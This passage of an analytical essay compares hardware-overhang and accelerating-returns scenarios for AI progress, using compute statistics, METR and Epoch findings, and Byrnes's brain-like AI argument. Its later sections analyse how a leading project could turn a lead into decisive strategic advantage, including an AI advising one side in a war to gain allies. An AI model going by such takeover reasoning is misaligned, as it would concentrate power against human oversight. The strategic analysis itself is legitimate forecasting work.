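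This acceleration does not require a backlog of hardware, because the community starts with no AI members and buys its machines as it goes, at the current price. The acceleration comes from the feedback. Without it, if computing power per dollar kept doubling every four years, a budget of R = 0.1 would make the community only 4.3 times as large after 11 years. The loop also differs from a software intelligence explosion because it works by making hardware cheaper.

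An overhang would start the loop at a higher value of C. If the project already owns enough machines to run AI equal to ten human communities, C begins at 11. With R still at 0.1, C then becomes infinite after 3.2 years instead of 11 years.

Solomonoff thought the infinity marked the point where the equations stop being valid, and he expected the community to become at least 100 times as large. He also saw that the loop depended on new hardware technologies arriving in time, as transistors and integrated circuits had. He wrote that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". His loop therefore needs something like Kurzweil's cascade. The loop also leaves out factories, so in it a better chip design lowers prices at once.

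### Will growth slow down?

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the growth assumptions behind forecasts like these. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold back the rest, that physical resources are limited, and that performance usually rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

A small change to Solomonoff's model gives some idea of how quickly research would have to get harder to prevent an explosion. If each doubling of computing power per dollar takes twice as much research as the last, the community grows only exponentially instead of becoming infinite, and at R = 0.1 it is 3.8 times its original size after 11 years. If the research needed rises more slowly, C still becomes infinite, but later. In the best-known estimate for chips, it rises much more slowly. Nicholas Bloom and three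 other economists calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over about 20 doublings, that is around 15% more research for each one. In this model, harder ideas therefore delay the explosion without preventing it. Thorstad's points about slow steps and physical limits are stronger, since Solomonoff left both out.

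The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks growth as a whole follows one large S-curve. According to Sandberg, Modis collected major turning points in the history of the universe from many sources and estimated how much complexity each added. A logistic curve gave the best fit, with the present about halfway along it, so change would slow from here. Kurzweil plotted the same turning points and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. Modis then criticised both Kurzweil's methods and the assumption of accelerating growth.

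The list of turning points supports both conclusions, so it isn't strong evidence for either. Modis inferred complexity from the gaps between turning points, and people remember recent events in more detail, which makes the recent gaps shorter. His view can be checked in better-measured fields, because the percentage growth rate on a logistic curve falls to half its early value by the midpoint. The computing power available to AI developers shows no sign of this slowdown, though computing power per dollar might.

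Hanson found another pattern in estimates of the world economy over two million years. As Sandberg summarises it, output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years when they farmed, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Growth was roughly steady within each era, and each transition took less than one doubling time of the era before it. The abruptness resembles a hardware overhang, but the growth rate jumped, not the level of output. Another change of similar size would leave the economy doubling every week or two, though two past changes are very little to base a forecast on.

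### How would people experience the two scenarios?

| | Hardware overhang | Accelerating returns |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Possibly very little, because AI can look stuck until the program works | Decades, for anyone who follows the trend |
| Smoothness | A long wait, then a jump | Many S-curves that add up to a smooth rise |
| Role of one discovery | Decisive | Small, because another method would take over |
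| Dependence on chips | Chips must already be good enough, but can then stop improving | Chips, or something that replaces them, must keep improving |
| Spread of the gains | One project has them first | Many people can buy them as prices fall |

Accelerating returns and a hardware overhang differ less in warning time than they seem to. Kurzweil points out that the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew at the same rate, from 20 million to 80 million nodes in two years, and everyone noticed. Smooth growth therefore gives plenty of warning only to people who plot it, since those who wait until it affects them get very little. With an overhang, even people who track progress may have no useful trend to plot.

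The two scenarios can also happen together. Suppose hardware and software normally each double the power of AI every two years. Software then stalls for ten years while hardware improves 32-fold, until a new method makes up all the lost software progress in a day, for another factor of 32. AI has become 1,024 times as powerful over the ten years, just as it would have without the stall. On a chart with one point per decade, the growth looks smooth. But an ability that was only just out of reach the day before would now have an overhang ratio of about 32. Kurzweil's smooth growth over the century is therefore compatible with Shulman and Sandberg's sudden jump in the decade that matters most.

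### Which one does recent progress resemble?

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts AI models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI based the first version on nearly 40 standard tests, or benchmarks. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The 13 record-setting models used to fit the trend line, released up to June 2026, all scored within about two points of it, which is less than two months of progress. Counting only record-setters makes the trend look tidier than it is, but a large jump would still be visible.

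The start of this trend looks like one of Kurzweil's changes of method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 when the older trend stood at about 133. The difference equals roughly eight months of progress at the old pace, though the uncertainty in the score is almost as large. Progress then continued at more than twice the old rate. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data going back to 2021, dated the change to April 2024 and estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Both analyses found that progress sped up, but neither found a jump equal to several years of progress.

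Progress may have sped up again in late 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, up from the previous record of 169. Extending the older trend to that date gives about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the new score was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of that range. One high score could be luck, but that is less likely here because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it by 17 November. The match also shows that Anthropic's lead was short.

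Better evidence of acceleration comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate on Anthropic's own version of the index was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

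For this comparison, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its exact speed. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If the central estimates are right, AI's help is adding about 70% of the earlier pace.

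That resembles Solomonoff's feedback more than a hardware overhang. It also differs from Kurzweil's equation, in which the extra speed comes from an outside supply of computing power. But a single doubling can't show that a loop will keep accelerating, and the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that this one wasn't yet self-sustaining in September. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

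### What can a steady index not rule out?

Whether progress looks steady depends partly on the scale. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested several measures of AI progress for acceleration, including METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time. It used the logarithm of that length because the trend was roughly straight only on a logarithmic scale. AI can therefore gain a fixed number of points a year on one measure while improving exponentially on another. Thorstad's point about slow returns to computing power has the same difficulty. A steady rise in chess ratings, for instance, doesn't show how useful a similar gain in research ability would be.

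The index also can't show how close AI is to an ability that no known method would produce. Like any record of existing programs, it would register a breakthrough only after it happened.

METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. They evaluated public models, so a developer could be further ahead with a system it hasn't released.

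Even steady improvement can have sudden effects. Sandberg describes a simple model, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. People barely notice differences between machines that are much less capable than humans. When the machines then pass through the fairly narrow range of human ability, their progress looks like a leap.

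Employers may see something similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. A model that falls slightly short may replace nobody, while one a few points better could take over the whole task. Its developer could then run as many copies as its machines allowed. The index measures how capable a model is, not how many copies those machines could run.

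## Is there a hardware overhang in 2026?

Whether there is a hardware overhang in 2026 depends on the kind of program. Developers are using nearly all the chips they can get to train and run programs built with today's methods, so there would be little spare computing power for a somewhat better program of the same kind. A program built on an undiscovered method might have a vast amount available, if it needed no more computing power than the brain seems to use.

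### How much AI computing power is there?

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) rates other chips by how many 8-bit calculations they can do per second compared with an H100. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If data centres need three to six months to get new chips running, about 12 to 16 million were in operation.

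Growth may have slowed a little since then. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep to that pace through 2026, the total sold will be a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, with between 33 and 42 million running.

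The capacity to run AI agents, which work through long documents and large bodies of code, is growing faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that figure with 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power. Agents spend much of their time waiting for data to move between a chip's memory and its processors, and newer chips have improved more at moving data than at arithmetic.

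### Are developers short of it?

Most signs in 2026 point to a shortage of computing hardware. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that in the spring Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while demand for its coding assistant surged. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%. Uko's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (2026) reported that by September both companies were looking for small data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts because their giant ones were behind schedule. In November Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

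Some evidence points the other way. Around the start of December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers knew of AI start-ups quietly trying to get rid of capacity. But unneeded machines have not stayed idle for long, because a start-up that rents out its servers has found another user for them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did the same on a much larger scale when it agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

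Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to compare supply with demand. It estimated how many tokens (words or parts of words) Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for medium ones, and only 500 million for the very long ones typical of demanding agents. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

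These ranges are too wide to show whether there was a shortage at the time. The growth rates are more informative. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would overtake the capacity for medium-length requests in less than five months if it started at the higher estimate, but would take more than four years to overtake the capacity for short requests if it started at the lower one. For very long requests, the higher estimate was already eight times what these chips could supply.

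Busy developers could still run some more copies of their models. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. If Anthropic moved all its research machines to serving customers, it could run a little over three times as many copies of its models, but it would have to stop training new ones.

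It could also rent more computing power. The five developers with the most probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as running smaller companies' models, choosing posts for social media feeds, generating images and doing scientific work. If those five divide their machines roughly as Anthropic does, taking over all the rest and stopping their research could let them run about six times as many copies as before. That would be a big change for the AI industry, but it is far below the ratio of 1,024 in the earlier example of a 20-year delay.

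Leading AI companies' room to increase their share of the world's AI computing power is also shrinking. In an example from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of that computing power and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years.

A new language model can still run as hundreds of thousands of copies on the day its training ends. This apparently large overhang ratio overstates the effect, because the new model mostly runs on machines that a slightly weaker model was already using. In the original argument, the program that ran as thousands of copies had no useful predecessor.

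### Does an ability become cheap after it appears?

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance does fall quickly. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a set of visual puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation, at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per puzzle, nearly 400 times less. o3's cost was so high partly because it tried each puzzle 1,024 times, which makes it a good example of a wasteful first program.

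This example is unusually dramatic. An Epoch AI analysis from March 2025 found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Prices also reflect cheaper chips, profit margins and competition. The 2026 estimate that Tadepalli uses, which excludes the effect of cheaper hardware, is only 3.2-fold a year.

That is still fast enough to matter when hardware is growing too. If the cost of running a system with a given ability falls 3.2-fold a year and the capacity to run a fixed model grows 3.4-fold, the world can run about 11 times as many copies after one year and nearly 120 times as many after two. These extra copies are not a hardware overhang, since they become possible only after the program exists, but they would matter to a government that judged a new AI system by its cost on the first day.

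Demand may absorb them. Token use has been growing about tenfold a year, nearly the same as this combined rate, and Epoch AI notes that lower costs create new uses. During a shortage, it expects everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models and people who want the most capable models to pay more.

### Byrnes's undiscovered method

All of this assumes that powerful AI will be a better version of what companies already run. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that somebody will instead discover a far more efficient kind of AI, which will go from obscurity to superintelligence within about two years.

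Byrnes starts from what he sees as the limits of large language models (LLMs). They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but gives them little to imitate beyond what people already know. He believes, though he doesn't try to prove it, that they will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

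People can do such things, so there must be a method for doing them. Byrnes thinks the method is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in a small genome that has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with this one brain design invented farming, science and computers, although evolution had not prepared them for any of these.

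Byrnes guesses that a program using the brain's method could match a person's ability and speed on about one gaming graphics card, and could even be trained on that card. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s working at full speed could do this in 12 days, which fits his expectation that researchers would use about that many chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

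He also thinks that once the method does anything LLMs can't, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. He compares the method to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned without human examples. Developers had to do a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but little more to get it well beyond that. He thinks a method that can reach human understanding by itself can also go past it.

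If all this is right, the takeoff would be sudden and would start with one small group. The owner could run the program faster, make it larger and copy it, so the takeoff wouldn't depend on AI improving AI. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance would be low and optimization power wouldn't need to rise. Byrnes expects that there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed, which would be a hardware overhang on the scale that Moravec's figures implied.

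He had changed little of this by early 2026. In an interview just after coding agents had become much better, he said he would probably have been surprised by how much LLMs could do. He also stopped saying that LLMs would "plateau", since they could keep improving at some things without ever matching people at others. He thinks they mainly lack the ability to keep building new ideas on top of new ideas. He doubts that millions of them, left in a sealed box for thousands of years with no new training data, would invent whole fields of knowledge, as people did.

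### How many brains could today's chips run?

Byrnes's figure of hundreds of millions of copies depends on a low estimate of how much computing the brain does. Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS is 10^14 operations a second. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10^23 operations, or roughly 3 × 10^14 a second if "lifetime" means the first 30 years.

The most careful source for a high figure is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. His estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms went up to about 10^17, and he thought there was a small chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

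An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second at its peak. The table assumes that 35 million H100-equivalents are running at the end of 2026 and that a leading developer has 7 million, about what OpenAI would have if its capacity quadrupled again during the year.

| Operations per second for one copy | All AI chips | One leading developer | Ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 700 million | 140 million | 200 |
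| 10^15 (Carlsmith's middle figure) | 70 million | 14 million | 20 |
| 10^17 (high figure) | 700,000 | 140,000 | 0.2 |
| 10^21 (Carlsmith's unlikely extreme) | 70 | 14 | 0.00002 |

Real programs use perhaps a third to two-thirds of a chip's peak speed, so these numbers are somewhat too high, but that error is small compared with the thousandfold gap between the first and third rows. Even in the third row, a leading developer would have an enormous overhang if the program existed. A group with ten chips would have an overhang only in the first two rows.

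Memory could be a much tighter limit than arithmetic. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If a program had to store one byte for each synapse, each copy of the program would need 100 terabytes. The Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's estimate of token supply have a total of about 800,000 terabytes of fast memory, enough for only 8,000 copies. By Moravec's figure, the same chips could do the arithmetic for roughly 160 million copies.

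Copies of a language model avoid most of this problem by sharing one set of stored values. Byrnes expects a program that keeps learning from its own experience, and copies of such a program would gradually diverge and could share less. His guess about the gaming card is right only if the brain's method can work with far less stored information than one byte per synapse. One byte per synapse would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the 32 gigabytes or so that the largest such cards hold. He may be right, because evolution had no reason to store information as compactly as an engineer would. But this assumption seems less certain than his estimate of the arithmetic.

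One of Byrnes's commenters made a related objection, that the brain's strength lies in its huge number of long-distance connections, which graphics chips handle badly.

The same commenter largely sided with Jacob Cannell, who has argued in a series of LessWrong posts that the brain is already close to the physical limits of efficiency. If so, no program is likely to do vastly more thinking per watt than a brain. That would make some of the wilder predictions about superintelligence less plausible, but it does little to rule out an overhang, because data centres use so much power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power 95 million brains. Even if chips did only 1% as much useful thinking per watt, OpenAI could have run nearly a million copies of a program that thinks as much as a brain.

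### Would somebody have found it by now?

The most obvious objection to Byrnes is that companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better AI methods and would have found one this valuable. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a newly shaped baseball bat that appeared in 2025. These don't support him much, because hardly anyone was looking for improvements such as a better suitcase. The nuclear chain reaction is a stronger example because it depended on discoveries in physics, and a better kind of AI might also depend on some discovery about learning.

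Byrnes argues that a simple idea can take talented people a very long time to find. Another of his examples is working out causes from data, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

Another reply is that LLMs will find the next method themselves, as part of the AI research they already do. Byrnes predicts that they will be no more than a useful tool for finding it, like a search engine or a programming library. METR has tentatively found that AI's help explains most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, which counts against Byrnes's prediction, though improving existing methods may be easier than inventing a new one.

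Byrnes answers that he cares about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it, which is reasonable for his purposes. But a small group in a basement is less likely to make the discovery, because the developers with the most chips can run the most AI researchers.

Another commenter suggested that researchers have only recently been able to afford the right experiments. A training run with a human lifetime's worth of computing, about 3 × 10^23 operations, now costs about $200,000, and the price might fall to $30,000 in five years. On this view, the failure to find the method before the 2020s is little evidence against it. But Byrnes expects training to take a fifteenth as much computing, which would cost about $13,000 at the same price per operation. If so, researchers have been able to afford the experiments for longer, and it is more surprising that they haven't found the method.

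Other critics think researchers have largely found it already. One cited Beren Millidge, a researcher with a background in neuroscience, who wrote that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same critic noted that several alternatives to the transformer now perform about as well as it does, which suggests that the gains come mostly from scale. Someone replied that these designs might have the same weakness because they take the same general approach. Settling the disagreement would require a working theory of the cortex, and neuroscientists still have dozens of competing theories.

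### Would the first version be weak?

Byrnes's most detailed critic in the comments accepted that a new method might appear but doubted that it would be fully developed from the start. The critic expected researchers to first build an inefficient version, combine it with LLMs and run it on a huge cluster. This version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match the best experts. Somebody would be using the same method and far more chips to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

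This fits the chess record, in which a 1997 program needed hundreds of times as much computing power as later ones. It also fits Go, where the step from skilled human to strongly superhuman play was short but still took about 30 to 300 times as much computing power by the critic's estimate, even with AlphaZero's methods.

Byrnes replied that takeoff would be slow only if something specific slowed it down. That obstacle would have to keep the method short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, even though the method was already good enough to impress people, and he couldn't think of one that would. In July 2026 he added that LLMs may have needed a long series of improvements because they rely so heavily on data and computing power, and that the brain's method would not rely on them so heavily.

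A second critic did suggest what the obstacle might be. Evolution works by small steps, each of them useful, so the brain's method probably contains several separate innovations. If there are 20, researchers might find a few, get a mediocre or very expensive AI, and then spend years looking for the rest. Another commenter pointed out that people copying a finished design may not follow the order in which it developed. Engineers improved the steam engine gradually, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. This is a good defence of Byrnes, but it applies only if researchers copy the brain rather than invent the method themselves.

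Byrnes also doubted that mixing in imitation would help the new method. He compared LLMs to the older Go programs, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors, which overtook those programs. The first critic answered that this comparison supports a slower story, because the older programs were already nearly as good as people and replacing them took vast computing resources. By that analogy, LLMs would be doing a large share of human work before the new method arrived.

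The critic's version still allows for an overhang. Suppose the brain needs 10^15 operations a second, and the first program needs 1,000 times as much computing as the brain, both to run and to train. A leading developer with 7 million H100-equivalents could then run 14,000 copies on the first day, and about 14 million once the program became as efficient as the brain. Only a few companies could afford to train it, since training would take about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 15 times as many as GPT-4. So Byrnes and his critic disagree more about how quickly the first program would improve and how many groups could build it than about whether spare computing power would exist.

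### What if there is no runway?

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas describe a point at which researchers understand the theory of AGI well enough to plan the remaining work. A government could then finish that work much sooner with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They call the period between that point and the finished system the "runway". There would be no runway if the last theoretical insight were enough to activate systems that already existed.

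The Manhattan Project took several years to build a bomb. Physicists already understood the principle of a chain reaction, but nobody had enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and most of the project's money went into plants to produce them. A hardware overhang would be like having already built those plants for some other purpose. In 2026, companies already have the data centres, and many also have engineers who know how to train and run large programs on tens of thousands of chips.

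Whether that would be enough depends on how well the new method suited these machines. If it needed only the kind of arithmetic that graphics chips already do, a developer could start training within days of understanding it. If memory or long-distance connections were the main limit, the first useful version might have to wait for new chips, which normally take several years to design and produce. If the method were merely inefficient, as Byrnes's critic expects, developers would spend a year or more improving it on large clusters, and governments that monitored the use of those clusters could notice.

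Byrnes expects the method to look like a minor research topic until shortly before it produces superintelligence, perhaps with a few benchmark results and some uses in robotics. At the extreme, a single training run lasting a couple of weeks might take it from irrelevance to superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. If chips keep getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, the same budget would buy nearly four times as much computing power in 5 years as it does today, and about 700 times as much in 25 years.

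## Why might an overhang favour whoever is first?

The first project to write the program has the spare machines to itself until somebody else copies the program or works it out independently. The value of this head start depends on how long it lasts and how quickly the project can grow in the meantime.

### How much is a lead worth?

Suppose a leader and a follower grow along the same curve, with the follower L months behind. If the number of copies each can run doubles every d months, the leader has 2^(t/d) copies after t months and the follower has 2^((t − L)/d). The ratio between them is:

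Leader / follower = 2^(L/d)

The time t cancels out, so the ratio stays the same as long as both keep doubling at this pace. The equation also applies to research output, or anything else that doubles steadily.

| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 | 64 | 4,096 |

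The claim that AI could be "winner-take-all" rests on the idea that rapid growth could turn a short lead into a large one. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that a state only a few months ahead when an intelligence explosion began could soon be many generations of technology ahead. They thought a gap that large was much more likely than a one-generation lead to let the state safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals. Leads of several years have happened before. The first five nuclear powers tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. With a doubling time of one year, the four-year American lead would be worth a factor of 16. With a doubling time of one month, the factor would be about 280 trillion, so growth would have reached some limit long before the four years were up.

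The leading AI developers are much closer together than that. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 within eight days. Even if everything doubles monthly, an eight-day lead puts a developer ahead by a factor of only 1.2, although a company's internal lead may be longer than release dates suggest.

A project might not need such short doubling times. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumes that AI produces something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, 30 years of progress would take about four months to three years. He thinks there is at least a 30% chance that one project could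 get far enough ahead.

His main example is weaker than it looks. He equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but if progress is 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. The lead is equivalent to 30 years or more only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

### What do the spare machines add?

Spare machines make the doubling time very short at first, because the project only has to copy the program onto them, which takes hours or days.

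Suppose the overhang ratio is 1,024 and the leader starts with one copy, then doubles its copies every week by moving machines over from other work. After ten weeks it runs 1,024 copies, while a rival six weeks behind runs 16, so the leader has 64 times as many. But the leader's machines are now full. If the rival owns as many machines, it also reaches 1,024 copies six weeks later. If both can then grow only as fast as the supply of new chips, doubling every nine months, the six-week lead gives the leader 1.1 times as many copies as the rival.

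The same thing happens more gradually on an S-curve. Under the logistic equation in Sandberg's review, a ratio that starts at 64 falls to 32.5 when the leader is halfway to the ceiling, 7.3 at 90% and 1.6 at 99%. An overhang by itself therefore gives the first project a large but temporary advantage, which it has to turn into a more durable one before its rivals fill their own machines.

The first developer could extend its lead by renting the machines a rival would need, or by setting copies of its AI to work on making the program more efficient, which would raise the limit on what existing hardware can do. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicts that self-improving AI will widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

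The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the doubling time would stay very short. As in Burtsev's model, the time needed to build each new AI limits the pace. If each one takes three months, a leader with a six-month lead has time to build only two, and each would have to be eight times better than the last to put the leader 64 times ahead. Improvements that don't require a new training run could come faster. Still, inventing a successor may take longer than copying the existing program onto spare machines.

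### When does a lead become decisive?

"Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for one project or state to dominate all others. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises his account. He thinks leading projects have historically been between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. A fast takeoff could be over before the second project's had begun. Even if the two takeoffs overlapped, the second project could be far behind when the first reached superintelligence, because growth would be speeding up.

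For this to happen, the leader has to keep its rivals from getting the program. In Kokotajlo's toy model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets is ahead, even if the others together discover far more. Its lead can grow as long as it doesn't lose too many secrets through leaks, spying and sales. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thinks an AI company can keep secrets better than a whole economy can.

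He also points out that the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb despite its spies. That delay is less reassuring for the leader in AI when there is a hardware overhang. Stolen bomb designs were useless without plants to make the fuel, but a rival that stole the AI program and already had suitable machines could start running it almost at once.

The leader also needs secure access to the machines it uses, and today's developers often use machines that belong to someone else. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres, for example, names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 and SpaceXAI as the owner. An owner that realised what its tenant was running could raise the price, end the contract or ask for a share of control. A government could also intervene. Bostrom expects that states which saw an intelligence explosion coming would want to monitor or take over the projects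 involved, though they might miss a small project that had been secret from the start.

Finally, the leader has to turn its technical lead into power. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War to argue that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be decisive, even against what was then the world's fourth-largest army. But the winning side in that war had already built its better weapons, whereas a project with thousands of copies of an AI would at first have only better designs. It would need factories, suppliers and probably soldiers to use them.

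Paul Christiano doubts that a small group could get this far. In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, he argues that new technologies normally spread because their owners gain most by selling them widely. To outcompete the rest of the world, a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive. One commenter replied that a smaller increase would be enough if the team stole resources or overpowered only the most important armies. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and that a firm that rich was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize those of others.

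The budget in this argument is out of date. Anthropic now spends about $18 billion a year on computing alone, so it would need a 560-fold increase to reach $10 trillion a year, compared with the 10,000-fold increase Christiano's team would need. A brain-like method might let a developer with 5,000 employees run 14 million copies of a human-level program, which would make its workforce 2,800 times larger. But output is unlikely to grow in proportion. In Davidson's equation, 1,000 times the labour made software progress only 2 to 32 times faster.

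Other routes to power depend less on output. A commenter on the same post cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease had weakened the empires and that many local people had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also find allies, by advising one side in a human war. This is a fair answer, but it makes the outcome depend on politics as much as on the size of the lead. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and didn't use it to dominate the world. Shulman and Armstrong expected that preserving an AI monopoly would take much less money and far fewer lives than preserving the nuclear one would have.

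### Could cheap hardware spread power instead?

The computing power that lets the first project run thousands of copies also lets poorer groups run a few. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that this is the main reason an overhang is undesirable. When hardware first becomes good enough for superintelligent AI, only companies or countries with large budgets can afford to build it. If the software comes later, small teams can afford it too. They are harder for regulators to find, and there may be too many of them to coordinate. In his worst case, anybody could create a superintelligence on a personal computer.

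Suppose the computing power to run one copy of an AI program costs $10 billion when hardware first becomes good enough, and the price halves every two years. If the program arrives 20 years later, one copy needs about $10 million worth of machines. If it arrives after 30 years, one copy needs about $300,000 worth. In the 20-year case, a company with $10 billion could run 1,024 copies, and a start-up with a thousandth of the money could run one.

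The overhang leaves the ratio between rich and poor projects unchanged, as the company still has about a thousand times as much money and can run about a thousand times as many copies. But without the overhang, the start-up couldn't run the program at all. Being able to run it matters a great deal if a single copy could help someone make a biological weapon, but much less if the start-up has to outcompete the company.

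*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same two effects for AI training. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The "performance effect" is that anyone who still spends $1,000 gets a better program than before. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first, and stay ahead while the older abilities spread.

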